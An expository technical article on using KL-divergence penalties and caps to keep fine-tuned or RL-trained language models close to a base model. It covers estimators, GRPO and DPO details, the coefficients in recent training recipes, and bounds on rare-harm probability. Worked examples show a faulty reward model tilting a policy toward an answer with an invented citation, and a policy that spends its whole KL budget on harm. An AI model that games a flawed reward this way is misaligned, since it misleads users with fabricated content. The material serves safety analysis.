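# KL-divergence bounds as a safety constraint on fine-tuned and reinforcement-learned policies

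## What does it mean to hold a policy close to a base model?

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in statistics in 1951. AI developers now also use it to limit how much a language model changes when they retrain it to earn a high score. They often subtract a penalty from the score for KL divergence from the original model, or cap the divergence at a fixed value.

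One safety argument for this practice is that if the original model almost never does some harmful thing, a retrained model that stays close to it may almost never do that thing either. Whether this can be guaranteed depends on what "close" means, how much behaviour it is measured over, and which model is used as the reference.

### Policies, base models and retraining

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model produces a response by sampling one token at a time, and multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole response. So a language model is also a distribution over complete texts, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats it as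 one.

A base model is the starting point for retraining, a large network that developers have trained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. It continues a passage roughly as its training text would have. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts this starting point with older reinforcement learning, where an agent began from random behaviour and had nothing worth preserving. Developers often measure divergence from a slightly later model, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual choice as one that has already had some supervised fine-tuning. The term base policy, written π0, refers to whichever model serves as the reference.

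Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as good answers people have written. It is still imitation, because the model learns to give those examples high probability.

Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of examples. The model produces responses, a reward function scores them, and training raises the probability of those that scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward function is an imperfect model that developers fit to people's judgements of which response is better. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the main purpose of the KL penalty as limiting the consequences of the reward model's errors, by keeping the policy's responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The policy produced by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning is called the modified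 policy, π.

### The divergence and its direction

For two distributions over outputs y, the definition is

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π0(y) ), summing over every possible y.

The fraction inside the logarithm is the likelihood ratio, which is π's probability of an output divided by π0's probability of the same output. The divergence is the average of its logarithm over the outputs that π produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains it in terms of an observer who sees the actions but doesn't know which of the two policies chose them. If π chose them, the KL divergence is how much evidence for π the observer should expect to collect.

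For example, suppose a customer-service model can only answer politely or insult the customer. The insult has probability 0.01 under the base model π0 and 0.10 under the retrained policy π. In KL(π‖π0), the insult contributes 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.01) = 0.230 and the polite answer contributes 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.99) = −0.086, for a total of 0.144 nats. In KL(π0‖π), the insult contributes 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.10) = −0.023 and the polite answer contributes 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.90) = 0.094, for a total of 0.071 nats. The first divergence is about twice the second for the same two policies.

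The gap between KL(π‖π0) and KL(π0‖π) widens as the base probability shrinks. Suppose π insults half the customers. KL(π‖π0) is 6.2 nats if π0 does so once in a million conversations and 13.1 nats if it does so once in a trillion, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. KL(π0‖π) stays just under 0.7 nats in both cases because it averages over what π0 does, and π0 hardly ever insults anyone.

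Cohen and colleagues call the KL divergence with the modified policy π first "safety-conscious" because it is large when π regularly does what the base policy almost never does, even where an ordinary distance between the two sets of probabilities would be small. This direction is also convenient to estimate, since training already draws samples from π. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert describes the estimate as sampling from the policy and scoring the samples under the reference.

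KL(π‖π0) penalises omissions lightly. If π drops outputs that make up half of π0's probability and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas KL(π0‖π) would be infinite. Lambert calls the behaviour that KL(π‖π0) encourages mode-seeking. Imitation minimises the divergence with the data first, which pushes a model to cover everything in its examples. The penalty for outputs that π makes more likely is limited too, because each log ratio is weighted by π's own probability, so an output has to be fairly common under π before it adds much to the total.

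*CARE-RFT* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, treats the unbounded penalty as a defect because it stops a model from building up probability on lines of reasoning to which the reference model assigned low probability. The objection is fair for mathematics problems, but a safety argument relies on this same property, and the formula does not distinguish between a novel proof and a novel harm.

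### From one token to a whole response

Language models choose tokens, but the harms that matter usually belong to whole responses. A chain rule connects the two. The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, the logarithm of a ratio of products is a sum of logarithms, and averaging that sum over π's responses gives

KL(π‖π0) for the response = Σ over positions t of E[ KL between the two next-token distributions at t ],

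where the expectation E runs over the text that π has written up to position t. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, use the rule in this form.

*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) points out that the chain rule takes the prefixes, the text preceding each token, from the first argument of the divergence. For KL(π‖π0), they must therefore come from π. Suppose a developer compares the two models token by token on a fixed set of documents and finds them nearly identical. The response-level divergence could still be large if π, when generating its own text, soon reaches prefixes unlike those documents, where the two models disagree.

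Small per-token divergences add up over a long response. Shifting a fair coin to 57 per cent heads gives a divergence of about 0.01 nats, too small a change to notice in one toss. At an average of 0.01 nats a token, a response of 1,000 tokens has a divergence of 10 nats. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, a response that π writes is typically some 22,000 times as probable under π as under π0. *VeriCache* (2026), a paper on compressing a language model's working memory, states the general form: if the expected divergence at every step is at least ε, the total over T steps is at least εT. A KL budget, D, is the largest divergence that a developer allows over a whole response, or over a whole episode for an agent that acts in an environment. A budget of 10 nats can describe the same model as a limit of 0.01 nats a token, although it sounds much larger.

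### The penalty and its optimum

The standard objective in KL-regularised training is to choose π to maximise

E[r(y)] − λ · KL(π‖π0),

where y comes from π, r(y) is the reward and the penalty coefficient λ sets the exchange rate between reward and divergence. Without the second term, Korbak and colleagues note, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. They stress that this happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

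With the penalty, the optimum has an exact form:

π∗(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Entesari and colleagues call it the exponentially tilted distribution. To see why it is best, substitute π∗ into the objective, which then becomes λ·log Z − λ·KL(π‖π∗). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, only when π equals π∗. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with π0 as the prior belief and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

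Three candidate answers to a factual question illustrate the tilt. One is plain and correct, one is correct and more polished, and one cites a study that does not exist. A faulty reward model gives the plain answer a reward of 0, the polished answer 1 and the answer with the invented citation 3. At λ = 1 the weights are 0.70 × e⁰ = 0.70, 0.29 × e¹ = 0.79 and 0.01 × e³ = 0.20. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.69, gives the probabilities in the λ = 1 column.

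| Answer | Reward | π0 | π∗ at λ = 2 | π∗ at λ = 1 | π∗ at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, correct | 0 | 70% | 57% | 41% | 10% |
| Polished, correct | 1 | 29% | 39% | 47% | 31% |
| Invented citation | 3 | 1% | 4% | 12% | 59% |
| KL(π∗‖π0), in nats | | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 2.21 |

As λ falls towards zero, the probability of the invented citation approaches 1 and the divergence approaches ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. At every value of λ, the penalty depends only on how unusual the answer was under π0, not on whether the citation is false. An answer with a base probability of exactly zero would stay at zero whatever its reward, but standard language models give every token some probability.

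Training a real network reaches this optimum only approximately. Entesari and colleagues, who adjust a frozen model by adding vectors to its internal state, observe that their method generally cannot produce the tilted distribution. The formula is still a good guide to what successful optimisation yields, and a theorem supports this for the capped version of the problem.

### A penalty and a cap

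A cap replaces the λ penalty with a limit: maximise E[r(y)] subject to KL(π‖π0) ≤ D. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that the solution is unique and is again a tilted distribution, with the strength of the tilt set so that the divergence equals the cap. In the example, a cap of 1 nat corresponds to λ ≈ 0.67 and gives the invented citation a probability of about 31 per cent. The paper also proves that any policy that respects the cap and comes within ε of the best achievable reward has a KL divergence from the optimum of at most ε/λ, where 1/λ is the strength of the tilt. Different training methods that come close to the best reward under the same cap must therefore produce similar behaviour.

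So each cap that binds has a matching penalty coefficient. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves the same correspondence for a related problem, in which the limit applies to the mix of perspectives that a model's answers express. But the matching coefficient depends on the reward, so only the cap guarantees a limit on divergence. Doubling every reward in the table while keeping λ = 1 moves the optimum to the λ = 0.5 column and raises the divergence from 0.30 to 2.21 nats. The same doubling does not change the optimum under a 1-nat cap.

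A penalty implies a limit on divergence if the reward is bounded. Any policy that scores at least as well as π0 on the penalised objective must gain at least as much reward as it loses to the penalty, so its divergence is at most the range of the reward divided by λ. In the example with λ = 1, this bound is 3 nats, ten times the actual divergence. If the reward is unbounded, this argument gives no bound.

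The coefficient is also hard to choose for practical reasons. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that an earlier method, trust region policy optimisation, used a hard constraint because no single coefficient worked well across problems, or even throughout one training run. That constraint limited how far each update could move the policy from the previous one, rather than its total distance from π0.

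A cap must also specify whether it applies to each prompt or to the average over prompts. Yang and colleagues apply theirs to each prompt separately. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) writes the RLHF constraint as an average over prompts. An average of 1 nat allows 100 nats on one prompt in every hundred if the others show no change. If dangerous requests are rare, the average is a poor measure of divergence on them.

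### Three policies and three premises

A safety argument usually involves a third policy, the trusted policy τ, which is the one people actually believe avoids the harm. In the customer-service case, τ might be a team of careful human agents, π0 a model that imitates their transcripts, and π the same model after reinforcement learning on customer ratings. Cohen and colleagues distinguish these three policies and require τ to be trustworthy only in avoiding the particular bad outcomes at issue.

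Let p be the probability of a harmful event under π0, and q its probability under π. A certificate is a proved upper limit on q, or on the expected cost of harm, with its assumptions stated. To get one from a KL bound takes three separate premises:

1. The base policy is safe: p is below some small, known number.
2. The modified policy is close to it: KL(π‖π0) is at most D.
3. Closeness limits harm: a theorem turns p and D into an upper limit on q.

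These claims need different kinds of support, and any of them can fail while the others hold. The safety of the base policy depends on how one particular model behaves in the situations where π will act. Confidence in τ does not establish that safety, because an imitator can give some probability to things that the people it imitates would never do. A developer also cannot skip π0 and reason from τ to π directly, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so two small divergences do not guarantee that the third is small. The step from closeness to a limit on harm is purely mathematical, so it holds for every pair of policies or for none. The open question is how tight that limit is when p is tiny and D is several nats.

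To establish that π is close to the base model, someone has to enforce the KL budget during training or estimate the divergence afterwards, using complete responses sampled from π. Developers do not always do this. Lambert reports that the penalty for diverging from a reference model is disappearing from the 2026 recipes for training tool-using agents.

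## How do developers limit KL divergence in practice?

Developers usually limit KL divergence with a penalty rather than a hard cap. During training, they estimate how far the model has moved from a reference model and subtract a multiple of that estimate from the objective. Methods differ in where they subtract the penalty, how they estimate the divergence and which model they use as the reference. These choices affect what a developer can later claim about the trained policy.

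### A penalty inside the reward

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, retrained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They taught it to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. People chose the best of several outputs, the team fitted a reward model r to those choices, and reinforcement learning then maximised a modified reward:

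R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · log( π(y|x) / π0(y|x) ),

where x is the prompt and y the response. Most papers write the coefficient as β. The logarithm averages to KL(π‖π0) over the responses that π writes, so maximising the average of R is the same as maximising the penalised objective of the previous section. For a single response the logarithm can be negative, and the response then earns a small bonus because π has made it less likely than it was under π0.

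The log ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so an implementation can penalize each token separately and add the reward model's score at the end. Suppose a three-token response has log ratios of 0.5, −0.1 and 1.6, which sum to 2.0 nats. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2, so a reward model score of 1.0 becomes a total reward of 0.8.

The reference in these experiments was a modified version of GPT-2. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues first fine-tuned it on books and then lowered the temperature, which makes sampling favour likely tokens more strongly. A divergence measured at one temperature does not describe the same model sampled at another.

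### What the penalty is for

Ziegler and colleagues gave three purposes for the KL penalty. It keeps responses varied, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In the style tasks, people judged only style, so the team also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they let the policy move further from the reference model, it earned more reward but wrote less natural text.

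OpenAI found a similar trade-off with InstructGPT, a model trained to follow users' instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), human ratings were poor when the KL penalty coefficient was 0 or 2, and best when it was around 0.01 to 0.02. That search optimised the average quality of ordinary responses, and the coefficient that does best on average may not prevent rare harms from becoming more common.

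Korbak and colleagues give a more principled reason for the KL penalty. They interpret KL-penalized reinforcement learning as approximating the Bayesian posterior obtained by updating π0 on the reward as evidence, so the penalty helps define the target distribution.

λ determines how far the evidence moves the prior. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by e^(1/λ), which is about 7 at λ = 0.5 but e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, at λ = 0.02, a value inside InstructGPT's best range. An exact posterior at that setting could favour responses that π0 would almost never write, provided the reward model scored them one point higher. Real training may stop well short of this. Ziegler and colleagues compared their policies with the estimated optimum on a task with a known true reward and found a significant gap after two million training continuations, which longer training mostly closed.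 Some of a model's closeness to π0 may therefore come from stopping early, and any safety argument that relies on this should state it.

### Steering towards a target

Ziegler and colleagues used fixed coefficients for summarisation, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They noticed that runs with the same coefficient but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let the coefficient adjust:

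e_t = clip( (KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

λ_{t+1} = λ_t · (1 + 0.1 · e_t)

The first line computes the relative error and limits it to 20 per cent in either direction. The second raises λ when the divergence is too high and lowers it when the divergence is too low. If the target is 10 nats and the current estimate is 15, the relative error is 0.5, the clip reduces it to 0.2, and λ rises by 2 per cent. At that rate λ takes 35 updates to double. The policy can stay above its target during that time, since the rule only changes the penalty on divergence and doesn't reject policies that exceed the target.

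The targets were 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text. Each continuation was 24 tokens long, so the targets equal about 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. A 1,000-token response at the higher rate would have a divergence of about 420 nats.

According to Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, developers moved from this adaptive controller back to small fixed coefficients, or to none. TRL, a widely used training library, dropped its adaptive controller in a rewrite. Many developers still plot the divergence during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

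### Estimating the divergence from samples

All these methods need a value for KL(π‖π0), which nobody can compute exactly for whole responses. GPT-2 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,257, which gives about 10¹¹³ possible continuations of 24 tokens. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* describes the exact computation as intractable and the simple sampling estimate as noisy, and notes that the estimate can even be negative. Summing over the vocabulary at one position is feasible, but it takes memory, and the text before that position still has to be sampled.

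Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, set out the three estimators that most training code now uses. Each takes an output sampled from π and its likelihood ratio w = π/π0:

- k1 = log w
- k2 = ½ (log w)²
- k3 = 1/w − 1 + log w

The customer-service example shows how they behave, if each reply counts as a single token.

| Sampled token | π | π0 | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
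| Insult | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.303 | 2.651 | 1.403 |
| Polite answer | 0.90 | 0.99 | −0.095 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Average over π | | | 0.144 | 0.269 | 0.144 |

The true divergence is 0.144 nats. Both k1 and k3 average to this figure, so their values are unbiased, while k2 overstates it by 86 per cent. The extra term in k3, 1/w − 1, averages to zero under π, so it doesn't change the mean. It also cancels much of the noise and keeps the estimate from being negative. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) confirms that, for language models, k1 and k3 are unbiased as values and k2 is generally biased.

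Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. A developer would need about 40,000 samples with k1, or about 200 with k3, to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true value. The bias of k2 was 0.2 per cent at that divergence and 25 per cent when the true divergence was 0.5.

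Even a low-noise estimator such as k3 can underestimate the divergence when the sample misses the events that cause it. In the table, almost all the divergence comes from the insult. About a third of batches of ten replies contain no insult, and in those batches k3 averages 0.005, about 3 per cent of the true value.

### Moving the penalty into the loss

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which many recent models use. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that this saves memory by removing the need for a separate network that predicts rewards. GRPO also adds the KL penalty directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, instead of including it in the reward. *DeepSeekMath* makes this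 change to keep the relative scores simple to calculate.

GRPO averages its objective, including the KL penalty, over the tokens of a response. A 10,000-token response that diverges by 0.01 nats per token therefore receives the same penalty as a 100-token response with the same per-token divergence, even though their total divergences are 100 nats and 1 nat. This makes GRPO's penalty coefficients hard to compare with those of earlier methods that penalize the total.

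Moving the penalty between the reward and the loss also affects the gradient, the direction in which training changes the network. Updating the network changes the average divergence by altering both the log ratio of each response and how often π writes that response. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that each placement captures only one of these effects. When the penalty is in the reward, the software treats it as a fixed score and adjusts only how often responses appear. When it is in the loss, the software adjusts only the penalty of the responses already sampled, because it cannot differentiate through the sampling. An estimator of the divergence can therefore be unbiased and still have a biased gradient.

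They tested the combinations by training two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 7,500 mathematics problems with several coefficients.

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero, so only noise | Unstable at some coefficients |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
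| k3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

GRPO normally uses the k3 estimator in the loss. Shah and colleagues attribute its stability to its average gradient, which is that of the opposite divergence, KL(π0‖π), computed token by token. This substitution is serious for safety because KL(π0‖π) gives almost no weight to harmful outputs that π0 almost never produces.

If π insults half the customers and π0 insults one in a million, KL(π‖π0) rises by 3.5 nats per unit increase in z, the log odds of an insult under π, while KL(π0‖π) rises by 0.5. If π0 insults only one customer in a trillion, the first slope grows to 6.9 and the second stays at 0.5. The second slope can never exceed 1, however rare insults are under π0. A GRPO run can thus log an accurate estimate of KL(π‖π0) while its penalty acts to reduce KL(π0‖π) instead.

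The k2 estimator gives a biased value for the KL divergence, but its gradient is correct on average when k2 covers a whole response. That gradient is the log ratio multiplied by the gradient of log π. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) therefore uses k2 in the loss for models that generate text by refining many tokens at once. In that setting, computing k3 over a whole response introduces an exponential that makes training unstable. If a developer applies k2 to each token separately, the gradient omits the effect of early tokens on the divergence of later ones.

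Another error arises when the training samples come from a slightly older version of the policy, as happens when a system generates a large batch and then makes several updates. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed GRPO, corrects for this by multiplying k3 by the current policy's probability of the token divided by the older policy's probability. The report says the uncorrected gradient works worst on tokens that π now makes much rarer than the reference does. If π gives a token probability 0.001 and the reference gives it 0.1, plain k3 raises that token's probability with a weight of 100, and this weight has no upper limit. The correction makes the token-level gradient unbiased and restores the direction KL(π‖π0). Shah and colleagues leave an unbiased gradient for whole responses sampled from an older policy to future work.

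In one set of experiments, adding the k1 estimator of KL divergence to the reward gave higher accuracy than adding the k3 estimator to the loss. With Qwen and a penalty coefficient of 0.05, accuracy was about 6 per cent higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19 per cent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. With Llama, the larger gain was on mathematics. Smaller coefficients, which weaken the penalty, gave better accuracy for both models. The tests did not measure harmful behaviour, but they show why a team competing on accuracy would be inclined to weaken the penalty.

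### The penalty implied by preference data

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same mathematics without a reward model or any sampling during training. It takes the formula for the tilted optimum and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = λ · log( π∗(y) / π0(y) ) + λ · log Z.

When people compare two responses to the same prompt, the Z terms cancel. DPO can then train π directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, with the loss

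−log σ( λ · [ log w(preferred) − log w(rejected) ] ),

where w is again π/π0 and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats the λ in this loss as a KL penalty coefficient and proposes adjusting it for each training example.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is derived from a KL-penalized objective, but training never estimates the divergence of the policy π from the reference policy π0 on π's own responses. The loss depends on the gap between log(π/π0) for the preferred response and log(π/π0) for the rejected one. With a penalty coefficient of λ = 0.1, a gap of 22 nats corresponds to a 90 per cent probability of the human choice. If the data always favour the same response, widening the gap further keeps lowering the loss. Training can also widen the gap by making the rejected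 response less likely, and the probability this frees can go to text that appears nowhere in the data. The link between the loss and KL(π‖π0) holds at the ideal optimum, with enough data to determine the reward of every response, but a finite set of comparisons provides little information about responses outside it.

### Recipes in 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek trained R1 with a small KL coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, ran for 10,400 steps and so used about 26 reference models. Only the first was the base model, so after the first 400 steps the penalty measured how far the policy had moved since the last replacement, not its distance from the base model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that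 a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

Other teams removed the KL term. *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods* (Hu, 2025) lists DAPO, a widely copied recipe for reasoning models, among the methods without a KL constraint. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) drops the penalty for simplicity and to save memory, since a penalty requires a second model to score every token. Lambert reports that the developer of GLM-5, a 2026 model for agentic coding, removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and that the developer of the Kimi models used neither a penalty nor a reference policy from K2 to K3. Lambert and his co-authors tested a small penalty in TMax, their recipe for agents that work through a command line. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on a coefficient of zero.

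The usual defence of these choices is that the reward has changed. A program that checks a mathematical answer is harder to exploit than a model of human preferences, so there is less need to keep the policy where a learned reward was accurate. This is a reasonable argument about reward errors, but it doesn't support the claim that π inherits the safety of π0, because a program that checks only final answers can't detect harm done along the way.

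Reinforcement learning may also stay fairly close to the original model without a KL penalty. Lambert cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that training on the model's own samples tends to reach the policies closest to the original among those that solve a new task. In their data, divergence on the new task predicted how much the model forgot of its earlier abilities, with an R² of 0.96. They measured KL(π0‖π), which suits a study of forgetting but is a much weaker measure of harmful behaviour that π0 almost never showed.

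Many developers now worry more about drift between the policy being trained and the one that generated its samples. An agent may take more than 20 turns to finish a task, and by the time its attempt reaches the training system, the policy has changed. Lambert describes several 2026 methods that discard tokens on which the two policies disagree too much. *DeepSeek-V3.2* similarly discards whole low-scoring responses when the disagreement is too large. A KL penalty can also limit this drift. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch and penalised divergence from the policy that had generated the current samples, with a coefficient of 0.04. Without this penalty, GRPO training collapsed on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. Such limits, like the clipping rule in proximal policy optimisation, keep each step reliable but do not cap the total distance from the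 base model.

OpenAI published the KL coefficients that worked for InstructGPT in 2022, but the companies behind today's leading closed models generally do not disclose the coefficient, the reference model or the measured divergence of the systems they sell. Without this information, outsiders cannot check whether the final policy is close to its reference model.

### What training actually enforces

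A fixed coefficient alone guarantees very little. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the argument from the previous section shows that any policy that does at least as well as π0 on the penalised objective has a divergence of at most 1/λ. At λ = 0.001, this limit is 1,000 nats, or 1,000 nats per token with GRPO's averaging. Actual divergences may be far smaller, but the penalty does not guarantee that.

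The penalty also covers only the prompts used in training, weighted by how often they appear. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run drew 32 questions at each step. A type of question that made up one in 10,000 of the training set would appear about once every 300 steps, or roughly once while each reference model was in use. If π began to behave very differently on those questions, the average penalty would hardly change. Training computes no penalty for types of prompt that never appear, and a run devoted to mathematics and code may include no requests for help with a crime.

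A developer who needs a value of D for a safety argument therefore has to measure it on the finished model, against the original π0, using fresh responses to the kinds of prompts the model will receive in use. The resulting estimate has sampling error and is least reliable for outputs too rare to appear in the sample.

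## How much does a KL bound limit the probability of rare harm?

Suppose that π0 is the trusted policy and that it causes some harm with a tiny, known probability p. A KL budget D then sets an upper bound on q, the probability of the same harm under π. This bound is the tightest that p and D alone allow, and it is high when D is several nats.

### From a KL budget to a limit on harm

Sort every possible response into two groups, harmful and harmless. π0 gives the harmful group a total probability of p, and π gives it q. The probability of one particular harmful response y is the probability of the group times the probability of y within the group, so the log of its likelihood ratio splits in two:

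ln( π(y) / π0(y) ) = ln( q / p ) + ln( π(y | harm) / π0(y | harm) ).

Harmless responses split in the same way, with 1−q and 1−p in place of q and p. Averaging over everything π writes gives

KL(π‖π0) = q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p)) + q·KL(within the harmful group) + (1−q)·KL(within the harmless group).

*ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, writes the divergence in this form. The last two terms are themselves KL divergences, so they cannot be negative. Dropping them and applying the budget leaves the central bound:

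q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p)) ≤ D.

The left side is the KL divergence between two distributions, each with two outcomes. The step that produced it applies the data-processing inequality, under which running the outputs of two distributions through the same procedure never increases the divergence between them. Here the procedure replaces each response with the label "harmful" or "harmless". An observer trying to identify which policy is acting cannot learn more from these labels than from the full text. *Certified Task-Conditioned Active Observability* (2026) uses the same step to prove a lower bound on the resources needed to tell two hypotheses apart.

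With p fixed, the left side is zero when q equals p and rises strictly as q increases, reaching ln(1/p) when q is 1. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses these facts to find the worst transition probability that a KL limit allows. If D is below ln(1/p), exactly one value of q above p makes the left side equal D, and that value is the upper limit on q. If D is ln(1/p) or more, the bound does not limit q, and π may cause the harm every time. The equation has no simple closed-form solution, but a binary search solves it quickly.

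### A harm with a probability of one in a million

| KL budget D, whole response | Largest q if p is one in a million | Largest q if p is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 nats | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 52% |
| 14 nats | 100% | 70% |
| 21 nats | 100% | 100% |

The 1-nat row can be checked by hand for p = 10⁻⁶. With q = 0.095, the first term is 0.095 × ln(95,000) = 1.089 and the second is 0.905 × ln(0.905) = −0.090, so the sum is 0.999 nats. A bound of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, allows q to reach 1.

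*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and so produces about one harmful output a day. A modified model within 0.1 nats of it could produce almost 12,000 a day. Guaranteeing fewer than 1,000 a day requires a KL bound of about 0.006 nats on the whole response. For a 1,000-token response, that averages six millionths of a nat per token, which is the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 50.17 per cent of the time.

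Real budgets are rarely so small. The targets of 6 and 10 nats in the early GPT-2 experiments would allow the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to rise to 48 and 76 per cent, respectively. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports much smaller divergences, from 0.0029 to 0.0071, after preference training of an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. To calculate a ceiling on q from a reported KL value, we need to know whether the value is a total for a response or an average per token. If these figures are totals, q can be at most about 0.12 per cent. If they are averages, a 500-token answer has between 1.5 and 3.6 nats, and the ceiling is between 13 and 30 per cent.

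### A policy that reaches the ceiling

The bound would be less worrying if the true worst case were much better than the formula. It isn't, because a simple policy uses the entire budget on harm. Take the largest q that D allows and set

- π(y) = (q/p) · π0(y) for every harmful response,
- π(y) = ((1−q)/(1−p)) · π0(y) for every harmless one.

This policy scales all the probabilities in each group by the same factor, so the proportions within each group stay the same. Both dropped terms are then zero, and the divergence is exactly D.

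Such a policy could start by tossing a biased coin that lands heads with probability q. On heads, it draws from π0 until a harmful response appears, and returns that response. On tails, it does the same for a harmless one. For p = 10⁻⁶, finding a harmful response takes a million draws on average. *PosteriorBench* (2026) sets almost the same task. It tests how efficiently an algorithm can find probable transcripts in which a model shows a rare behaviour, so that developers can study the behaviour before release.

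Reinforcement learning can reach the same policy without any search of this kind, because the policy is the tilted distribution for a reward of one for harm and zero otherwise. With p = 10⁻⁶ and λ = 0.086, the penalised optimum has a divergence of 1 nat and causes harm 9.5 per cent of the time. The rest of its responses have the same distribution as π0's harmless responses.

Most modified policies will cause harm much less often than the bound allows, because most of the divergence from training comes from changes in tone, format and length. That divergence appears in the two terms that the bound drops. A developer could in principle estimate the divergence within the harmless group and subtract it from the total. But if the total is 10 nats and the target for harm is 0.006, the estimates would need to be accurate to better than one part in a thousand, and sampled estimates of KL divergence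 are noisy.

### Why rarity gives so little protection

A looser form of the bound makes the pattern easier to see. Expand the logarithms on the left side. The terms that contain only q are together at least −ln 2, and the term in 1−p is never negative, so

q ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

For p = 10⁻⁶ and D = 10, this formula gives 77 per cent, close to the exact bound of 76 per cent. For D = 1, it gives 12 per cent instead of 9.5 per cent. The formula is a poor approximation when D is below about 1 nat, because the ln 2 term alone adds 5 percentage points.

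The rarity of the harm enters only through ln(1/p). Making the harm ten times rarer under π0 raises the cost of certainty by 2.3 nats. A one-in-a-trillion event costs 27.6 nats, only twice as much as a one-in-a-million event. The reason is the weighting by π's own probability: a policy that causes harm 1 per cent of the time pays only 1 per cent of the log ratio, however enormous the ratio is. (The χ² divergence averages the ratio itself, and its ceilings are much lower.)

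For a KL budget of 10 nats to keep q below 1 per cent, p must be at most about 10⁻⁴³⁷. With a budget of 1 nat, p must be at most about 10⁻⁴⁶. No test could establish either figure. With 0.1 nats, the limit on p rises to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, which is demanding but within the range that people try to measure. Reducing the budget therefore helps far more than making the base policy safer.

### Pinsker's inequality

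Many papers use a simpler result, Pinsker's inequality:

|q − p| ≤ √(D/2).

The proof in *ThinkSafe* starts from the two-outcome divergence, D. As a function of q, D has value zero and slope zero at q = p, and its second derivative is 1/(q(1−q)), which is never less than 4. D is therefore at least 2(q−p)², and rearranging gives |q−p| ≤ √(D/2).

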